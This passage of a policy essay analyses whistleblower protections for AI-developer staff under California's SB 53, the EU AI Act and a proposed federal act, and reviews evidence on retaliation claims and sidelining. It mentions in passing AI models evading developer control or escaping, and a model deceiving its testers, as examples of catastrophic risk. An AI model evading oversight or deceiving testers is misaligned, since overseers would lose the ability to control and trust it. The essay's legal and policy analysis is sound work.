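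SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to FindLaw. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds this definition ambiguous. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be a critical safety incident. Only part of the safety team would qualify on a narrow reading. The act excludes contractors on either reading, though developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

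The definition of catastrophic risk is the greater obstacle. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping somebody create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

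These conditions produce some odd results. An engineer's report qualifies if she thinks a model has a one-in-two-hundred chance of escaping control and killing 10,000 people, which is 50 expected deaths, so long as a court regards that chance as material. Her report does not qualify if she is certain that the model will escape and kill 40 people. It also does not qualify if the model will give bad medical advice that kills 500 people one at a time, because there is no single incident and none of the three forms applies. LawAI also points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large.

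The law is more useful when a company has broken a rule. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI explains that any employee, whatever their duties, can report a breach of these rules under California's general whistleblower law.

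SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and the clear-and-convincing burden of proof, but it does not define retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note to employers, uses the phrase "retaliatory adverse employment actions", which suggests that courts would apply the *Yanowitz* test.

Large developers must also run a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. This gets a warning past a hostile manager, but nobody has to give a reasoned decision on the argument, and the statute provides no appeal. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects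 her only if she has reasonable cause. As LawAI notes, a sincere but poorly founded report could leave her without protection if colleagues worked out who had sent it.

An injunction is probably the best remedy for sidelining. An engineer who kept her salary has lost no wages, so damages may be small. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of this size. Under SB 53, however, a judge can grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the treatment will frighten other employees. In principle, a court could put the engineer back on the launch review before the launch.

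### The amendments of September 2025

SB 53 covered more workers until a few weeks before the governor signed it. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature describes protection for "employees and contractors of large developers who report risks or noncompliance". The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September confined the new protection to employees in safety roles. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and the legislature released no correspondence showing who had asked for the changes.

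*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Wiener cited as the basis for the law, called whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency. The expert panel behind the report favoured broader protections than the law provides. According to the Public Press, it recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that AI companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The first point has some merit, because a worker facing dismissal for good reason might file a report to protect herself. The second is weaker, because the act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to newspapers, and the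 California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law.

The critics overstate their case in places. The Public Press's comparison table lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, but the statute covers danger from a foreseeable risk, as the article itself acknowledges for catastrophes. The table also lists aviation law as protecting reports of any safety hazard, whereas the main federal statute refers to violations of aviation safety rules. Their complaint about who qualifies for protection is much stronger. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a model has begun to deceive its testers, but the act does not protect her warning unless she can point to a broken rule.

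New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsors relied on the state's existing whistleblower law, which includes a test of substantial and specific danger. LawAI notes that a serious danger to even one person can meet that test.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the act. Article 19 of the Directive forbids a long list of treatment, and a researcher at a developer's Paris or Dublin office who reports an infringement and then suffers such treatment is presumed to have been retaliated against. The Directive also covers contractors, former staff and relatives who work for the same employer. It takes effect through each member state's own law, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would have trouble relying on it.

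An engineer's report must still concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. If she thinks a launch would leave such a risk unmitigated, she can describe her objection as a suspected infringement. The company will reply that it assessed the risk and judged the remaining risk acceptable. She needs only reasonable grounds for her belief, so she could be protected even if the regulator later sided with the company. Probably few courts, if any, have ruled on such a dispute yet.

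### The proposed federal law

No American federal statute specifically covers AI developers' staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would change that. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In their example, an employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether she could safely have told the government under current law.

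The bill's wording still leaves room for dispute. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a reportable violation as including a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a specific danger. A director who read the engineer's report, thought about it for a week and launched anyway will say he responded. The engineer would have to show that she reasonably believed the response was inadequate, so the court would have to revisit the argument she lost at the company.

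According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let a worker take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and she could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. A sidelined worker who kept her salary would have no lost pay to recover, so she would depend on the other remedies.

The bill has not passed. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500 reported on 5 November that it was still pending. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes the final text of the defence bill as still under negotiation. If it passes without the amendment's language, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress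 ends in early January. The Democrats will then control both chambers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are openings for AI bills with support from both parties, but divided government makes their timing uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, could weaken California's whistleblower protections without mentioning whistleblowers. The House bill would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If it overrode SB 53's transparency rules, employees would no longer have breaches of those rules to report, and would be protected only for reporting catastrophic risks. However, according to an explanatory document that one of the bill's sponsors issued on 19 November, more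 protective state laws would stand.

### The launch review under each law

The table applies each law to the engineer in the launch-review example, assuming that the product is an AI model, that she raised her objection only with her manager, and that the launch broke no rule.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does her objection qualify? | Is losing the seat bad enough? | Who must prove the reason? |
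|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if she fears a catastrophe as defined | Possibly, if it harms her work or prospects | She shows a contribution; the company must then clearly prove an independent reason |
| California, general law | Yes | No | As above | As above |
| New York, general law | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Possibly | Mostly she does |
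| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only at a listed company or its contractor | No | Probably, under the *Burlington* test | As under SB 53 |
| Britain | Yes | Probably, if she gave facts showing a danger to someone | Probably | The company must show its ground |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes, if employed in a member state | Only if she reasonably suspects an infringement | Yes | The company, once she shows a report and a detriment |
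| Proposed federal act | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and she reasonably thinks the response inadequate | Probably | Likely as under SB 53 |

Every clear "no" in the table is in the column about her objection. A legislature that wanted to protect people like her would therefore do more by protecting reports of serious danger even when the danger is legal, as Britain and New York already do. Adding more kinds of mistreatment to a list would help little. The drawback of the broader protection is that judges would have to decide whether an engineer's worry about a lawful product was reasonable, and some managers would hesitate to move anyone who had ever raised such a worry.

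The answer also depends on what companies promise. Suppose the developer had promised in its published framework not to release a model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The engineer's estimate of one in two hundred would then be evidence that the launch violated the framework, and therefore SB 53, so any employee in California who reported it would be protected. A precise limit therefore gives a developer's own critics a legal claim that they would not have under the vaguer wording most developers have used.

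## What legal protection changes in practice

A right to sue helps an engineer only if it changes how her manager behaves or gets her a remedy afterwards. Reformers expect both. They think a manager who may have to justify her removal to a judge will hesitate, and that colleagues who see this will report dangers they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law succeeds when legislators tailor it to the ways a particular industry silences people. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) cites OpenAI's dismissals of that October as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises, because a company that polices itself can share what it wants and hide the rest.

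Sceptics reply that claims come late, rarely succeed and do not stop sidelining. Brian Martin, who proposed the double standard test, called whistleblower protection an illusion in a 2003 article. He argued that the law usually acts after the reprisal, and that it shifts the dispute from the danger to how an employer treated one worker. Employers' lawyers are also sceptical, but they think most claims fail because the cases are weak.

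Figures on reprisal claims measure only part of the effect of legal protection. They cover people who complained to an agency or a court, so they leave out reprisals that managers decided against.

### The first years of Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its ban on retaliation uses the contributing-factor test, which favours workers, and one advocate called it "the promised land". Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, studied every decision in the first three years, published or not. OSHA, which investigates these complaints first, found for the employee in 13 of the 361 it resolved, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges, who hear the appeals, found for the employee in 6 of 93, or 6.5%. Employees' success rate did not improve as lawyers got used to the act. By mid-2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims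 and rejected 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010).

Most of these employees lost before anyone decided why their employer had acted. Moberly found that OSHA based about two-thirds of its rejections, and the judges about 95% of theirs, on a missed deadline or on the claim falling outside the act. The judges often held that the act did not cover private subsidiaries of listed companies, or that the employee had reported fraud in general rather than fraud on shareholders.

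Employees originally had 90 days to file a complaint, and a third of those who lost before a judge had missed that deadline. Congress doubled it to 180 days in 2010. A short deadline is especially hard on sidelined workers because, unlike a fired employee, they may not know when the retaliation began. Boisjoly took about a month to realise that Thiokol was keeping him away from NASA, and an engineer who is gradually dropped from mailing lists could easily take longer.

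When OSHA did consider whether the report had caused the treatment, employees won 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before the judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying a test meant to favour employees, partly because it lacked money. He may be right, but the judges found for only six employees in total, so the 55.6% must come from about ten cases, and the workers who reached the judges probably had better evidence than most.

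The Labor Department's inspector general also found that OSHA investigated badly. About 80% of the whistleblower investigations it reviewed from the year to October 2009 lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. So one cannot infer from the low success rate whether the complaints had merit, since a careless investigator can overlook evidence from either side.

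### Recent American figures

OSHA publishes its decisions under each whistleblower law. The table totals those decisions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 under three laws that cover employers discussed earlier, and under all the laws together.

| Workers covered | Decisions | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or taken to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 23 (14%) |
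| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) |
| Listed companies (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 172 (21%) |
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,422 (18%) |

One complaint in four succeeds if settlements are included, and OSHA does count them as positive outcomes for the worker. Without settlements, the rate is one in a hundred. Sceptics and reformers can therefore cite different success rates from the same data, and both be correct.

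OSHA upheld only two complaints from nuclear workers in six years, which is surprising given the industry's strict regulator. The regulator may deter most reprisals, so that few well-founded complaints arise, or nuclear operators may document their decisions well enough to win. The totals fit both explanations equally well.

These percentages also leave out complaints that never became cases. In the 2025 fiscal year, workers sent OSHA 14,125 complaints and the agency opened 3,352 cases, according to its budget request for 2027. OSHA screens out complaints that belong with another agency or that no law covers. If an engineer objected to a launch that broke no rule, her complaint might well be screened out, and the table would not count it even among the unsuccessful cases.

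Unfinished investigations were 151 days old on average in 2025, down from 187 a year earlier, but a two-month launch review will still end before anyone rules on a critic's place in it. The budget request would also reduce the whistleblower programme's funding, cut its staff from 114 to 76, and transfer responsibility for every law except the basic workplace-safety one to a new Office of Civil Rights. That office would take over nuclear, aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley complaints.

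OSHA sorts its figures by the law each complaint was filed under, not by what the employer did, so they can't be used to compare how sidelined and dismissed workers fare. Sidelined workers do sometimes win settlements. OSC (2025), the federal office that handles complaints from government employees, describes a laboratory scientist who said her agency had reassigned her after she reported safety problems in the lab. The agency settled, paying her $47,000 and raising two of her appraisal ratings.

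The summary does not mention whether she got her old post back. She had also objected to the COVID vaccine, taken part in an inspector general's investigation and filed a discrimination complaint, so if the agency retaliated, the lab report may not have been the reason.

### British tribunals

People in Britain often say that only 3% of whistleblowing claims succeed at a hearing. In *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, the barrister England (2023) traces this figure to the 1,961 claims that workers made in 2020–21. Of these, 3% succeeded at a hearing and 10% failed at one, so about a quarter of the claims that reached a full hearing succeeded. Of all the claims, the state conciliation service settled 33%, workers withdrew 28%, and most of the rest ended when a tribunal struck them out or dismissed them after a withdrawal.

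England estimates that about two-thirds of all claims ended in a settlement, assuming that most people who withdraw have settled. That may be too high, because claimants can also withdraw when they run out of money. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of a study the government published in July 2025, puts claimants' legal costs at tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds and the success rate at about 4%.

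A quarter is still a poor result compared with employment claims overall, where claimants won about 62% of hearings (8% of all claims succeeded at a hearing and 5% failed). Part of the gap arises because many ordinary claims concern unpaid wages, which a payslip can settle, while a whistleblower has to prove why they were treated badly. Legal representation also matters. *Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal*, a University of Greenwich report, found that people who combined a whistleblowing claim with a discrimination claim did worse on both and were more likely to have no lawyer.

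More recently, none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26, according to Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success*. If each case had a 3% chance of success, the odds against 519 failures in a row would be about seven million to one, so bad luck cannot explain the result. Either something changed sharply in the tribunals or the official count missed some successes. I would not treat one quarter as typical, and I don't think a worker deciding whether to sue should either.

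Ollivent (2026) reports in *Employment tribunal claims* that whistleblowing claims rose from 2,928 to 6,842 in a year, and that some employment claims take more than two years to be listed for a hearing. The charity Protect, which advises whistleblowers, points out that the judge cannot investigate the danger they reported, which frustrates people who hoped the hearing would put it right.

Dismissed workers have one fast remedy, called interim relief. A tribunal usually hears the application within about seven days and can order the employer to reinstate the worker or keep paying her until the full hearing, but she must apply within seven days of her dismissal. An engineer who has been removed from the launch review but not dismissed cannot apply, and may have to wait two years for a full hearing, like other claimants.

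### Settlements and weak claims

Suppose 100 workers bring claims, of which 40 are sound and 60 are unsound. Employers can tell fairly well which claims are sound, so they settle 30 of the sound claims and 10 of the unsound ones. The judge then hears 10 sound claims and 50 unsound ones, decides all of them correctly, and finds for the worker in 17% of them. If employers became more afraid of losing and settled all 40 sound claims, the success rate would fall to zero, although the law would be working better.

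A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was sound. England notes that employers in British tribunals rarely recover their legal costs, even when they win. A company that expects to spend £50,000 defending a hopeless claim may sensibly pay £10,000 to settle it. Settlements are also usually confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the worker got her duties back or only received money. A sidelined critic who wanted to keep arguing about the launch has lost more than she has won if she is paid to leave.

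The 1% and the 24% therefore don't measure how many workers deserved to win, but they do suggest that a worker probably won't get a ruling in her favour, and that if she gets anything, it will most likely be a settlement.

Legal protection has not ended reprisals either. Britain has had a whistleblowing law since the late 1990s, but in Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), 71% of callers to its legal advice line said their employer had victimised them, bullied them or pushed them towards resigning. Like Rothschild's figures, this one comes from people already in trouble, and it cannot show how many more would have suffered without the law.

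### Whether protection brings reports forward

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA when their state's unemployment benefits became more generous. American states set these benefits themselves and raise them at different times, so researchers can use the increases to measure how much the fear of retaliation deters workers from complaining, as they could with a change in the law that affected only some workers.

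This is good evidence that fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, because the workers were reporting real workplaces to a real regulator. It also suggests that unemployment benefits are a cheaper form of protection than a lawsuit, since a dismissed worker normally gets them without having to prove that her boss retaliated. But benefits do little for someone who is sidelined, because she still has her salary, and if she resigns, most states will refuse to pay unless she can show good cause.

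The same two researchers and Aiyesha Dey studied cash rewards in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue and keep part of the money recovered. Rulings by regional appeals courts have made such suits more attractive in some regions than in others. Where the incentives grew stronger, people filed more suits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share ended in settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, one would expect that share to fall.

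An experiment gives more support to people who worry about false reports. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), participants acted out a workplace in which an employee could report an employer for misconduct, truthfully or not, and a prosecutor then decided whether to investigate. An unproductive employee could use a false report to avoid dismissal. When employees only had to claim they believed their report to be protected, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against misconduct. Requiring some factual basis for the report reduced both problems.

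California's law for AI developers comes close to the second rule by requiring reasonable cause, and the experiment is some evidence for that choice. But a false report of misconduct is a lie about a fact, whereas a safety critic usually offers a judgement about risk. An engineer can be wrong about whether a one-in-two-hundred risk is tolerable without lying, and the prosecutors in the experiment did not have to deal with errors of that kind.

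Promises of protection can even discourage reporting. In a 2016 experiment set in an audit firm, Wainberg and Perreault found that people were less willing to report misconduct when the firm's policy explicitly promised to protect them from retaliation, probably because a detailed promise reminds readers of what could happen to them. A company that copied the EU Directive's long list of forbidden treatment into its staff handbook might alarm the people it meant to reassure. But one experiment about a hypothetical report is a weak reason to leave such lists out of a law, because courts need them even if staff handbooks omit them.

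### Colleagues' reactions to rewards and anonymity

Laws do little to stop colleagues from shunning a critic. In two experiments, Ryan Sommerfeldt found that people were less willing to work with a colleague who had reported misconduct, and even less willing if that colleague had received a reward.

Keeping the reporter's identity secret removed only the extra dislike caused by the reward. The original dislike remained, and people who did not know which colleague had reported became less willing to work with anyone in the group, including those who had not reported.

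These findings are awkward for reformers, who often favour rewards and anonymity. A reward may persuade an engineer to report a danger, but it may also make her colleagues treat her worse for doing so. Anonymity spreads the harm across the team of eight, whose members may start to suspect one another. Both remedies may still be worthwhile, because preventing a disaster matters more than avoiding a few months of suspicion. But a policy that increases reporting can also worsen the isolation of each person who reports, and a count of reports would not capture that harm.

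### Do employers switch from dismissal to sidelining?

People who see sidelining as hidden retaliation predict that penalising only dismissal will lead employers to sideline critics instead. None of the studies described here measures whether this happens. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos counted complaints, Dey and her co-authors counted lawsuits, and the experiments recorded what people reported or whom they would work with. To test the prediction, researchers would have to record both dismissals and lost duties among critics, before and after the penalties for dismissal increased.

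The indirect evidence is mixed. Two examples fit the prediction. Federal employees are hard to dismiss, and Rehg and colleagues found that the most common reprisal at the military base they surveyed was a poor appraisal. Frank, a state employee in Alford's book, was given a janitor's closet as an office after a commission made his agency take him back.

Most American companies, however, can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, and exclusion from decisions was still more than twice as common as demotion among the private and public employees in the 2013 ethics survey. Employers evidently sideline people even where they could dismiss them fairly easily. Laws against retaliation do make it riskier to dismiss someone who has just filed a report, so the survey result does not refute the prediction. But it suggests that legal risk is only one of several reasons for sidelining, and perhaps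 not the main one.

Britain will soon provide a better test. According to Ollivent, in January 2027 the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal claims will fall from two years to six months, and the cap on compensation will end. About six million more employees will be able to claim. Whistleblowers can already claim from their first day, so the change matters most to critics whose warnings do not qualify as protected disclosures or who cannot prove they were dismissed for making one. It will make dismissing these critics riskier for employers, but not leaving them out of meetings.

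A researcher could survey employees with between six months and two years of service, who gain the new right. Suppose that in 2026 employers dismiss eight of every 1,000 such employees after an objection and sideline ten. If the figures for 2027 are four and fourteen, employers have replaced some dismissals with sidelining. If they are four and ten, the law has deterred dismissals without increasing sidelining. A comparison with longer-serving employees could show whether something else changed that year, though the end of the cap will affect them too. The survey should count cases per 1,000 employees, not per 1,000 objectors, because safer jobs may encourage more people to object, and their objections may be milder and annoy managers less.

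### Proposals for AI developers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with fraud and safety violations the most common subjects. Some information was missing, so several of the rates are ranges. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases. Harassment, which included ordinary workplace hostility, occurred in 27% to 37%, and unjust dismissal in 20% to 30%. Whistleblowing hurt the person's career in about half the cases and helped it in at least 17%.

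Half of these people first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, nearly as many as had feared retaliation. A law against retaliation addresses that fear but not the doubt about whether anyone would act.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known people whose reports had some effect. An engineer who lost her seat, said nothing in public and moved to another company would not be on either list. The figures are therefore more useful for understanding how a report develops than for estimating anyone's risk. The dataset is public, so someone could check whether government whistleblowers, who are harder to fire, more often lost duties instead, but the check would be rough because only 13 of the cases come from government and 16 from companies.

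Beri and Baker draw on this material and the economic literature to recommend a government office that would receive reports about AI developers. It would pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, accept anonymous reports, and employ enough people to read them. It would also ban retaliation, ideally acting against it without waiting for a victim to complain, and advise workers who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They warn that the American securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in 2024, had only 30 to 50 people to sift them, and paid 47 whistleblowers.

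Rewards would do little for the typical safety critic. A reward is a share of a penalty, so there is none if the launch broke no law. Even where a developer has broken its own safety framework, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of a penalty, and at that rate the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Beri and Baker recognise the problem and suggest larger penalties or a larger share.

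Their proposal to enforce the ban on retaliation proactively is more promising for someone who has been sidelined. They do not explain how it would work, but an inspector could, for instance, ask a developer each year who had left its launch reviews and which of them had objected to a launch. The critic would not have to sue or even know that she had been singled out.

It is hard to judge so soon whether the new AI laws will do better than Sarbanes-Oxley. California's took effect in January 2026, and the EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act followed in August. A contested claim under either law could easily take longer than that to reach a judgment, and a settled claim might never become public. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the reports that AI developers' staff make to that office, but the totals will not include concerns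 raised only with a manager.
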